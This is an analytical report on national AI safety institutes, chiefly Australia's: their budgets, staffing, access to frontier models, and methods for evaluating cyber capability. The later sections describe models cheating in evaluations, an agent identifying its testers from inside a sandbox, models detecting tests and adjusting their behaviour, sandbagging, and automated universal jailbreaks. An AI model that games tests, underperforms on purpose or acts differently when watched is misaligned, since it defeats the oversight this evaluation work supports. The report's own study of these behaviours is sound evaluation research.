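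Recruitment was difficult because each job combined several kinds of work. A senior scientist had to design experiments on frontier models, publish research, represent Australia abroad and explain the results to policymakers. The general manager's job was broader still, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources advertised for someone who knew frontier AI research in depth, understood Australian regulation and could work with the intelligence agencies. Very few people anywhere have done all of these things, and applicants also had to be Australian citizens. That rule is normal for the public service, but it excludes many of the foreign researchers who work in Australian universities and companies. The department did let people work from anywhere in Australia rather than move to Canberra.

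The gap in pay makes the problem worse. In 2025 American AI companies commonly advertised research posts at more than US$300,000 a year, not counting shares. The Australian institute offers research scientists and engineers at most about US$120,000, and its head of research and testing at most US$140,000. Weatherall noted that OpenAI spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025. At that rate, the company would spend the Australian institute's four-year budget in less than ten hours. Testers don't need to match developers' spending, but they compete with them for some of the same staff.

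Britain responded by paying its technical staff outside the civil service's usual scales. In 2025 the institute advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, with an allowance for technical skill on top of the basic civil service salary. That maximum, nearly US$200,000, is well below what a leading company pays but roughly 40% more than the best-paid technical post in the Australian advertisements. Australia kept to normal public-service grades. Under its planning papers, recruitment would follow the established procedures for public servants, and new staff would face the same security and conflict-of-interest requirements as everyone else.

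Security vetting is needed for good reasons, but it takes time. The general manager of Australia's institute, for example, needs a clearance that gives access to secret material. Checking somebody's finances, travel and associates can take months, and a good candidate may accept another job in the meantime. Conflicts of interest are especially awkward in this field because the people who know frontier models best have often worked for the companies that make them. A former employee may still own shares in the company, have friends there or hope to go back. An institute can require people to declare such interests, sell the shares and stay out of tests of a former employer's models. But if it has only five testers, excluding one from tests of a major developer's models removes a fifth of the staff available for that work.

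Secondments, in which one organisation lends an employee to another for a fixed period, could fill some of the gaps. A tester on loan from the British institute would bring experience that Australia has not had time to build up. Someone on loan from a developer would have inside knowledge of the latest models, but should probably not test any, because each would be either their employer's product or a rival's.

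Australia has nonetheless recruited some experienced people. In the first half of 2026 it appointed Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist who had led the Royal Australian Air Force's work on AI, as general manager. Charlton announced in July that Professor Paul Salmon would join that month to lead research in safety science. He also said the team included people who had worked at Google DeepMind and the British institute, but did not say how many. Under the planning papers, the institute was to have an in-house capability to test frontier models by 30 April 2026, but Charlton described tests carried out "with technical partners" in its first month. The in-house capability may have come later than planned, or the institute may simply have preferred to begin with help.

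Competition for these people may soon increase within the government. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reported a plan for a new regulator in November 2026. A regulator would need many of the same specialists and could offer them a role in enforcement.

### What departures did to the American center

Most of the people who have left the American center were senior leaders, including two directors in 2026. The center kept testing models and working with developers through much of this period.

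The center publishes fewer results than it used to. A staff shortage or instructions from above could explain this, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which. The damage to continuity from changing directors is easier to see. Developers share confidential details with a tester partly because they know and trust particular people, and each new director has to earn that trust again. Other staff also have less reason to turn down a company's job offer when they don't know who will run the center next month or what its purpose will be.

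Federal News Network's October commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) called on the government to start rebuilding its expertise at once. The planned increase to US$28 million would help, but slowly. New recruits need time to learn the tests and get clearances, and a center that has just lost its leaders has fewer people to train them.

### The dispute over Australia's budget

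The Australian government announced its institute in November 2025 without saying how much it would cost. Ayres, the industry minister, told a journalist that such figures were best left to the mid-year budget statement. In that statement, published in December, the government allocated the institute just under A$30 million, an amount critics have called too little ever since.

Supporters of a bigger budget often cite a late 2025 survey of 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy. Good Ancestors, an Australian policy and research charity, asked them what they hoped for from the institute and what might stop them or people like them from working there. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reported that 90% considered an overly bureaucratic culture a deal-breaker, and more than half said the same of funding below A$10 million a year. The most popular attraction, chosen by 68%, was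 the chance to build strong international connections. On the institute's mission, 58% wanted it to cover both catastrophic risks and broader harms such as bias and loss of privacy, 31% preferred catastrophic risks alone, and 11% preferred only the broader harms.

Failure First, a research blog, reported that 77% of the survey's respondents recommended a budget of at least A$25 million a year, and that over half wanted more than A$50 million. These figures deserve some caution because the blog is unsigned and Cyber Daily's account of the survey does not include them. On the staffing assumptions used above, A$25 million would pay for 70 people and A$50 million for 140.

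The survey is useful evidence about recruitment, because its respondents were the kind of people the institute needs to hire, but it is much weaker evidence about how much Australia should spend. People who work on AI safety are likely to think it deserves more money, and some of them might have benefited from it. Good Ancestors was not neutral either, since its chief executive, Greg Sadler, was also the spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety. Respondents may also accept a real job despite conditions they called deal-breakers in the survey. The institute's budget exceeds A$10 million in only one of its first four years, and it sits inside a large government department with the usual public-service rules. It has still hired people from Google DeepMind and the British institute, though nobody knows how many others decided not to apply.

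In April 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, called for far more funding in Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*. Chaney proposed up to A$100 million a year, about thirteen times the current average and close to what Britain spends. The article noted that this would be tiny beside a federal budget of A$735 billion. Chaney argued that British funding was 16 times higher and had won Britain early access to new models, though the funding may not explain the access. On economic grounds, Chaney also argued that companies that test and certify AI would gather in countries with credible institutions, and that a government with its own experts would be less likely to overreact with heavy regulation.

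The point about regulation is the more persuasive of the two. A regulator that cannot tell a serious risk from a minor one has good reason to restrict both, and a group of technical advisers would cost very little compared with a badly designed law. The article offers less support for the idea that testing companies would follow the institute to Australia. It cites an estimate that AI could add A$115 billion a year to the economy by 2030, but that figure is for AI as a whole, and none of it obviously depends on the institute. Hiring would also be difficult. A$100 million a year would pay for about 280 people, and a country with few experienced frontier-model testers could not hire that many quickly without taking them from elsewhere or lowering its standards. A budget that rose in stages would avoid this.

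The argument reached the Senate on 2 June 2026 at an estimates hearing, where senators question ministers and officials about spending. The Senate Economics Legislation Committee's *Proof Committee Hansard* (2026) lists David Pocock, an independent senator, among those present. Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget*, for the Australian Associated Press, that Pocock asked why the institute had so much less money than its British and Canadian counterparts, and why the government had not publicly announced Conroy's appointment. He said the government was "out of step with most Australians" on AI and its effects on democracy, society and jobs.

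Dudley-Nicholson compared Britain's A$120 million a year with Australia's A$29.9 million over four years, which makes Britain's annual budget 16 times Australia's average. Canada's C$10 million a year is only about 40% more than Australia's average, and in 2026–27 Canada and Australia will spend almost the same.

Pocock had asked about money. Ayres replied that the government had made a "substantial investment" and that the institute sat inside the relevant department, much like the British and Canadian ones. That comparison is accurate about how the institutes are organised but does not address their funding. Ayres also said that more staff were coming, that "this capability will evolve over time", and that the existing staff would "get stronger and better".

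The published budget peaks in 2026–27, falls by about a quarter the following year and then stays close to A$8 million, so it does not grow in the way the reply implies. Unless the government adds to it, rising salaries will gradually reduce the number of people the institute can employ. A new institute does improve as it fills its vacancies and its staff gain experience, and giving this one A$100 million before it had a general manager would have been wasteful. Ayres did not rule out more money later. According to Weatherall, a significantly larger budget had strong support at the AI Safety Forum in Sydney in July.

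## How institutes get access to models

An institute can test a model only if the developer provides it, or if anyone can buy or download it. Access ranges from an ordinary subscription to a full copy of the model, and the same test can mean different things at different levels of access. Developers provide nearly all access before release voluntarily, and since 2026 this access has also depended on the government of the country where the developer is based.

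### From the public product to the weights

At the lowest level of access, the tester uses the public product like any other customer. This is enough to show what an ordinary user can get from the model and whether its safeguards hold against jailbreak attempts. It is a poor way to measure the model's capabilities, because a refusal hides what the model would otherwise have answered. The model is also already on sale, so any warning comes late.

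If the developer provides an early version before release, the institute can run the same tests while there is still time to fix a fault or delay the launch. But developers often keep changing a model right up to release. If the final version differs, the institute has tested a model that the public never used, and only the developer knows how much the model changed.

Testers can measure a model's abilities more directly if the developer removes or loosens its safeguards. This shows what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards or stealing the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), for example, describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and refuses certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is more permissive in those fields, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic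 gave Fable's filters a wide safety margin, so they also block some harmless requests. A tester with access only to Fable could easily underestimate the model's ability to break into computers. Testers could measure how much the safeguards hold back by comparing the two.

Internal information includes the developer's test results, training data records, descriptions of safeguards and incident reports. With it, a tester can check whether the model saw the test questions during training, which would make a high score meaningless. If the developer got a much higher score on a similar test, the tester also has reason to suspect its own methods. A company may also use a model internally for months before selling it, and outsiders can hardly study that use without the company's records.

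A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy has the model. A tester with the weights can run the model on its own computers and ask it classified questions without the developer seeing them. It can also examine the model's internal workings, or retrain the model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. Developers of closed models have good reason not to share the weights, since a leaked copy would give away their main asset. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British institute, told The Guardian that AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). A testing body with twenty staff would probably be even easier to steal from.

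These levels don't always come in order. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the developer may publish almost nothing about how it trained the model or the results of its own tests.

### What the agreements promise

Institutes usually arrange early access through a memorandum of understanding, which is a written agreement to cooperate. It normally creates no legal duty, so the institute cannot enforce it if the developer changes its mind.

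The American center has known agreements with more AI developers than any other small institute. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Japan's institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025, and the Australian government signed a memorandum with the company in 2026. Anthropic said it would share findings about its models' capabilities and risks with the Australian institute and take part in joint evaluations. This commitment may be weaker than it sounds, because a joint evaluation could mean two weeks with an unreleased model or a shared test of one already on sale.

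The time an institute gets with a model matters as much as permission to test it. An American executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme for evaluating frontier models up to 30 days before release, according to War on the Rocks, a national security website. A month is plenty of time to run tests but very little to build them, so an institute without tests ready may learn little from early access, however cooperative the developer is.

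Institutes also agree to keep secrets. Developers want to protect their plans and methods, and both sides have reason to keep a working jailbreak secret until somebody fixes it. But when an institute publishes nothing about a model, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing, reported privately or never saw the model at all. The American arrangements are especially obscure. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the administration had still not published its framework in October. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped developers from sharing them with other governments.

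Developers give institutes access because they get something in return. The most obvious benefit is free work by specialists, some with access to classified knowledge. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the British institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and a company would rather hear about a vulnerability from a tester than from an attacker. Outside testing also makes a company's claims more believable. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged the risk from the model's ability to automate AI research to be low, and said that tests by the nonprofit METR were consistent with that judgement. Cooperating also makes it less likely that governments will force developers to give access later.

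### The complaints of 2024

British MPs began to worry about access within months of the institute's founding. On 28 May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee praised the institute's staff but expressed "major concern" that it could not access developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee believed that some developers had refused early access, breaking their agreement at the Bletchley Park summit. In comments published by WiredGov, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, said he wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models.

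Without a new law, the institute could do little to penalize uncooperative companies except name them publicly. That would have been awkward, because it would have embarrassed the same companies the institute was asking for models.

Access widened over the next two years. On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been "one of only a handful of organisations" with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In another debate transcribed by Westminster Brief, a minister said that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they released their models. "Engaged with" could mean much less than full testing, and ministers naturally present their own institute well. But when Anthropic released a model without British testing in September 2026, journalists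 reported it as the first time, which suggests that early access had become normal for at least that company.

### The American request of September 2026

By then developers were no longer the only ones deciding who could use their models. On 12 June Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "by any foreign national", including the company's own foreign employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that Anthropic cut off every customer because it could not easily separate foreign customers from the rest. The government lifted the restriction later in the summer. By July, though, the White House was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, called the resulting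 system "voluntary" in name only.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and did not give it to the British institute. The company wrote that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office responded that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic" (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The institute did get to test OpenAI's new Astra model that week, which OpenAI rated as a "critical" cybersecurity risk. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes how some people saw a "protectionist" trend among American developers.

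The likely explanation is in a Politico report of 24 September by Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge, which said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) summarises the report. The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, with the stated aim of ensuring that American systems were secure before the models went to partners. A senior official said the administration wanted this "because they're American companies", and that the policy had applied to every new frontier model.

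A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Two days before the report, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treated these as further models the British institute would not get to test.

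The official's claim of a consistent policy is hard to reconcile with the British institute's early access to Fable and Astra. American agencies may have gone first each time and finished quickly enough for the British to test the models before release. If so, the request only required Britain to wait its turn, but that can have much the same effect as a ban. When a company gives testers a few weeks and the first tester uses all of them, the second gets the model after the public does.

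The administration reversed the decision in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story based on a report in The Telegraph, said that developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Butcher, summarizing the same report, attributed the reversal to private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and listed Google DeepMind alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. The 17 days usually given for the interruption is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The wait for Mythos 5.1 was about 40 days from the model's launch.

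As of December 2026, the British institute has regained its access to models but still has no legal right to it. On 1 December it published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards off, so its access to OpenAI's models, at least, goes well beyond the public product. Two weeks earlier, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release", and listed the lack of a legal power to obtain models among ten gaps in British AI policy.

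### Whether a bigger budget earns access

Kate Chaney claims in Pearls and Irritations that Britain got early access because of its funding. She bases this on the example of Mythos. The British institute had tested the first version by April 2026, but Australia had no opportunity to test it.

The events of September are close to a natural experiment on this claim. The British institute had the same money, staff and tests as in June, but it lost access to Anthropic's newest model because of a decision in Washington. METR, a nonprofit, did test Mythos 5.1. The American center gets access first, with about an eighth of the British budget. Money was not enough in 2024 either, when the British institute was already much better funded than its counterparts and MPs were complaining that it couldn't get models.

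For American models, the American government's consent now seems to matter more than anything a foreign institute can buy. That doesn't explain why Britain was ahead of Australia in the first place, which was probably because Australia's institute was still being set up in April 2026. It had few people who could have tested Mythos, and Chaney herself doubted that it could have contributed much. Alliances don't explain much of the difference, because both countries belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group of five English-speaking countries. The developer's home country doesn't explain it either, since Anthropic is foreign to both. Security may have helped Britain, whose institute works closely with the national cyber agency, but Australia's institute works with the Australian Signals Directorate, and Anthropic seems unlikely to have considered Canberra unsafe.

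The most plausible version of her argument is that money lets an institute build skills that make developers more willing to work with it. An institute with more than a hundred technical staff and a large stock of tests can find problems that the company missed, while one with two or three people per subject will more often repeat what the company already knows. A small institute could still be useful to a developer in a narrow field where it has unusual expertise, and Singapore's had red-teamed a frontier model by 2024 on a budget not much larger than Australia's. More money would probably help Australia make good use of access and ask for it with more confidence, but it would not protect that access if the White House intervened with a developer.

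### Testing without permission

An institute that has no agreements can still test any product on sale in its country. Many important questions concern released products, such as whether a chatbot's safeguards work in the local language. But the tester can't remove the product's filters, and the developer may suspend an account for repeated questions about nerve agents. The developer may also update the model during a series of tests, so that later results aren't comparable with earlier ones. Lutnick's order showed that foreign testers can't count on this kind of access either. When Anthropic cut off all its customers in June, an Australian researcher with an ordinary subscription lost access to Fable 5 too. A member of the House of Lords said the company had been given less than 90 minutes' notice.

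Open-weight models are a more dependable alternative. Once an institute has downloaded one, nobody else can take it back or change it. With enough specialised chips, its researchers can strip out the safeguards, examine the model's internal workings and run secret tests on a computer with no internet connection. Institutes also don't have to wait for the US government to review these models first, at least for now, because the administration's pre-release reviews cover only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

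How well open-weight models substitute for the best closed models depends on how far they trail them, and the gap has become fairly small. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in cybersecurity, the field in which governments most want early warning. The companies that make closed models also have stronger unreleased ones, so an institute that relies on downloads is further behind the frontier than these figures suggest.

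Even so, Anthropic announced the first Mythos roughly six or seven months before October. By that measure, Australia could have downloaded, without asking anyone, a model with something like the hacking ability of the one it had no chance to test in April. This would be too late to influence the release of Mythos, but still in time to tell Australian banks and hospitals what attackers could soon do with a free model.

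Open-weight models are also worth testing for their own sake. Their developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, whereas a closed developer can withdraw a dangerous model or tighten its filters. The British MPs noted that Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control once released. A small institute that concentrated on them would be studying the models its government is least able to restrain later. But it would miss whatever is unique to the best closed systems and learn nothing about how their developers use them internally.

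### Depending on goodwill

Critics of voluntary access worry that it gives institutes a reason to soften their findings about a company's current model so that they can test the next one. An institute might describe a serious weakness in mild language, delay publication until the company is ready, or leave a comparison between rival companies out of its report. It could do any of this without lying, and outsiders would rarely notice because they can't see the draft.

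The British reaction to losing access to Mythos 5.1 fits this worry to some extent. The Cabinet Office spoke of close collaboration and did not criticise Anthropic or demand the model. But it may have been careful because Anthropic seems to have been following its own government's wishes, so a public quarrel with the company would have been unfair and probably useless. British ministers were also trying in private to get the decision reversed, and they succeeded. The institute has also published results that a developer would not have chosen for its marketing, including its December finding that two OpenAI models could break into a hardened company network unaided. That finding is limited evidence of independence, because it supported the "critical" rating OpenAI had already given the models. A better test would be a case where the institute publicly contradicted a company that said its model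 was safe.

Defenders of voluntary access reply that compulsion would produce worse information. A law can require a company to hand over a named model or document, but testers often don't know what to ask for. In a cooperative relationship, an engineer might mention that the model behaved oddly last week, or that a certain prompt nearly got past the filters. The company may also put effort into preparing a version without safeguards and explaining how to get its best performance. A company under legal order is more likely to send everything through its lawyers and provide only what the order requires. The difference could be large for a small institute, which has few staff to work out what a reluctant company left out.

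This is a good argument against relying on compulsion alone, but a less convincing one against having any legal power, because a tester can seek voluntary cooperation and still have legal powers available. The American center's own agreements are voluntary, but the companies that signed them know that the same government took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market in an afternoon. Neither Britain nor Australia could easily do the same. Most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British and Australian jurisdiction, so a legal right of access, which the MPs want for Britain, would work mainly because developers want to sell there. Britain might be a large enough market for the threat of losing access to it to persuade them, but Australia would find this harder, especially if Washington told the companies to refuse.

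## How a model is tested and what the result can show

An evaluation starts with a danger someone is worried about and ends with a report on one version of one model. The steps in between are much the same whether the subject is hacking, biology or fraud. One example is a hacking test published on 1 December 2026 by the British institute (AISI), in which two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, attacked a simulated company network named Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in without human help in every run they completed.

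A team of ten testers could do parts of such an evaluation alone but would need help with other parts. The division below is rough and depends on who works at the institute.

| Step | What a small team can do itself | What it usually has to borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a harm | Find out which decision the result would inform | Intelligence about real attackers |
| Define the ability | Write down what a model would have to do | Advice from specialists in the subject |
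| Design tasks | Questions and simple tasks, especially in local languages | Simulated networks and weapons-related tasks |
| Seal the environment | Set up existing software | Security engineers and secret facilities |
| Elicit | Improve prompts and allow repeated attempts | Computing time and the developer's advice |
| Score | Automatic marking, reading a sample of the logs | Statistical tools and expert markers |
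| Compare with experts | Small trials | Published results from larger trials |
| Check safeguards | Jailbreak attempts on the public product | Specialist attackers and automated attacks |
| Report | Methods, results and limits | A review by outsiders |

### From a feared harm to a set of tasks

According to a summary the AI Security Institute published in July 2026, France's institute advises evaluators who are short of time and money to first establish who will make the decision their work informs and which results would change the next step. For example, if Australian officials would give hospitals the same security advice whatever a model scored, a small team should spend its time on something else. The French institute also recommends starting with light tests and going deeper only where they find a signal.

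For Zero Energy, the harm was a cyber-attack on a well-defended company by a model with nobody guiding it. Testers then have to define what a model would need to do to cause that harm. OpenAI has a similar definition for its own models. A model reaches the company's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had put earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". Before Astra's release, it said it could not rule out "Critical".

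AISI's aim was close to the second part of that definition. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) asks whether a model can find and exploit a way into a company network by itself when the designers have not planted one. This question is specific enough to test, although people can disagree about how well defended a network must be to count as hardened.

The tasks vary a great deal in how much work they take. Questions with fixed answers take little, but show only what a model knows. In a "capture the flag" task, the model has to act on its knowledge by exploiting a weakness to reach a hidden piece of data. The Decoder reported that AISI uses 95 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty, and that two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, helped to build the advanced ones. AISI used this outside help even though it has more than a hundred technical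 staff.

A cyber range tests whether a model can complete a whole attack rather than one part of it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its ranges as simulated networks in which experts have arranged weaknesses into a chain. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an AISI range that simulates a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

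When testers don't plant a route, a success is more impressive because the model has found something they did not put there. But a failure is harder to interpret, because there may be no way in. AISI dealt with this by testing several models. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, which would have meant little by itself, but the two Astra models did. Their success showed that a route existed and that GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, had failed to find or use it.

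A small team could not build a Zero Energy, but it can start with existing tests. In November 2024 AISI released dozens of ready-made evaluations for free as Inspect Evals. Developers may train on the questions in public tests, deliberately or by accident. A small institute therefore gets more from its own effort by writing private tasks about things it knows better than anyone else, such as scams in a local language or how its country's public services check identity.

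### Setting up the environment and drawing out the model's ability

Testers run an AI agent inside a sandbox, a sealed set of virtual computers meant to keep the agent from affecting other systems. They also need software to send the model its instructions, give it tools, record what it does and score the result. AISI built its own software for this, called Inspect, and made it free for anyone to use in April 2024. The institute has since released tools for building sandboxes and, in June 2026, an "Engineering Playbook" that includes other parts of its research software.

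For a small institute, Inspect is probably the most valuable thing Britain gives away. It lets a few engineers run a serious test without first spending a year building their own software. Using the same software as other institutes also makes results easier to compare and repeat. The institute still has to decide what is worth testing, and Inspect doesn't make a badly configured sandbox secure.

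The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the prompt was unclear, a tool was missing or the tester stopped it too early. Testers try to rule out the other explanations by revising prompts, supplying better tools and allowing more attempts. They also set how much computing each attempt may use, usually by capping the number of tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes).

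A cheap test can understate what a model can do, for example by setting a low cap. AISI found that raising the cap also changed how fast the best models appeared to be improving, so a small team that keeps the cap low to save money may also underestimate the pace of progress. The team should at least publish the cap next to the score and, if it can afford to, repeat a few tasks with a much higher cap.

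In the Zero Energy test, the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated US$50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve runs at the median cost of US$168 would cost about US$2,000. Any institute could afford that if it were lent the network.

### Scoring the runs and comparing them with people

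Scoring is simple when a task has one right outcome. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its last run. GPT-5.6 Sol, the control, failed every run.

An expert or a second AI model has to mark longer answers, such as a plan for a laboratory experiment. Automated marking is cheap enough for a small team, but someone has to check the marker against human judgement. In 2025 AISI published a statistical framework for this check.

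Testers also have to check the logs, because a model can reach a correct answer without using the skill they wanted to measure. For example, it might find the solution in a file they forgot to remove. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so scores published without checking how the model got them may be misleading. AISI has released two tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, that help testers search and follow an agent's logs, which can be far too long for a small team to read in full.

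AISI compares models with people using "time horizons", which relate a model's success to the time human experts need for the same tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon at 80% reliability succeeds about four times in five on tasks that take an expert two hours. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

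Good human comparisons take a lot of people and time. If ten security specialists each spend two days on a set of tasks, that is twenty days of skilled work before anyone has tested a model. To measure uplift in biology, testers also need two large enough groups of volunteers, one with the model's help and one without. A small institute can reuse published comparisons, such as British ones, but only if it tests the model on the same tasks.

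### Checking safeguards and writing the report

The Zero Energy result does not show what a member of the public could do with GPT-6.2 Astra, because the released product has safeguards that AISI switched off for the test. A separate test is needed to measure how well those safeguards hold. Small teams can contribute to that work, particularly in languages that developers have tested less. But if three people type prompts for a week without success, that is little evidence that the safeguards hold. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems, and an attacker with that kind of method would get past safeguards that had stopped the three people.

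The last step is to report the results. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be open about a test's purpose and method, but should withhold details that could spoil the test for later use or help someone misuse a model. The AI Security Institute summarises this as a balance between transparency and "selective disclosure". The balance is hard to strike for cyber tests, because a full account of how a model broke into a network would also show others how to do it.

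The published findings from Zero Energy have other caveats besides the missing safeguards. No active defenders were watching for an intruder or shutting down the machines it had entered. An attack that sets off alarms may fail in a real company, but in this test alarms had no consequences for the model. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The result therefore shows what they could do from that better starting position, and leaves some doubt about how they would have done in the harder version AISI had meant to run.

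Despite these caveats, the NCSC advised that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). This advice seems right, because many organisations have weaker defences than Zero Energy and few have someone watching their network overnight.

### How far chance can move a score

Suppose a model solves 60% of 50 tasks. Those tasks are a sample of all the similar ones the testers might have written, and another 50 would have produced a different score. The standard error estimates the size of this variation as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. Here it is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or about 0.069. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 14 percentage points either way, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be from 46% to 74%.

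With 500 tasks the margin falls to about 4 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so a team that wants to halve it has to write four times as many. This is difficult when each task takes a specialist several days. Small differences between models in a short test are therefore often noise. If a second model solved 70% of another 50 tasks, the 10-point gap would be well within the margin for the difference, about 19 points.

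For a perfect score of 12 successes in 12 runs, the same formula gives a margin of error of zero, which wrongly implies that AISI has shown GPT-6.2 Astra could never fail. It is better to ask how low the true success rate could be. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still get 12 out of 12 in about one of every 20 sets of runs, so the result is good evidence for a success rate of roughly 80% or more.

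That figure applies only to Zero Energy. Twelve runs on one network provide a lot of evidence about that network, but much weaker evidence about others than single runs on twelve different networks would. AISI has published free statistical software, HiBayES, that accounts for this kind of grouping. Another of its tools, optstop, continues testing where the results are still uncertain and stops where they have settled, which should help institutes with limited computing budgets.

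Rare faults are the hardest for a small team to find. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once in every 10,000 uses, the chance of seeing this at least once in 300 trials is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁰⁰, or about 3%. The testers would therefore miss the fault about 97% of the time and might reasonably report that they had found no problem. If people used the chatbot a million times a day, the fault would appear about 100 times a day.

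To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault, the team would need about 30,000 trials. Running that many is easy, but reading the answers at two minutes each would take one person 1,000 hours, or about half a year. Testers can do better by targeting the conditions likely to trigger the fault. If they suspect that it occurs when users describe symptoms in slang, for example, they can run thousands of those conversations and mark them automatically, but this only works for faults that somebody has thought of.

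### Why passing a test is weak evidence of safety

A model passes a test for dangerous abilities if it does not complete the dangerous task. Testers can use statistics to estimate how much chance might have affected that result, but not to judge whether the test was any good. The most common problem is poor elicitation. Someone else may get the model to succeed by finding a better prompt, connecting a better tool or paying for more attempts. A small institute has less time for elicitation than a large one, and much less than the thousands of users who start experimenting on the day of release.

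A model might also recognise that it is being tested. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, writes that recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, and that access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve the problem. Rost bases this on other people's research rather than new measurements. In a more concrete example, AISI put an open-source agent named OpenClaw in a sandbox on the institute's research platform in April 2026. Despite the countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

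One experiment can't establish how often models recognise tests or how their behaviour changes when they do. But if a test environment reveals the name of a well-known AI testing body, a capable agent probably won't always mistake the test for real use. Recognition could ruin a test of whether a model *will* deceive a user, because the model may behave well only while it appears to be under observation. In a test of whether a model *can* break into a network, recognition matters mainly if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has run an exercise to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

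Tests also go out of date. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post on OpenAI's published figures, notes that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, but 39.0% on a new version made from flaws discovered in the previous three months. The old version may have overstated the model's ability, since information about older flaws has had more time to enter training data. An outdated test can also understate ability. If its tools and tasks are two years old, a model may fail at something an attacker today would not bother to try.

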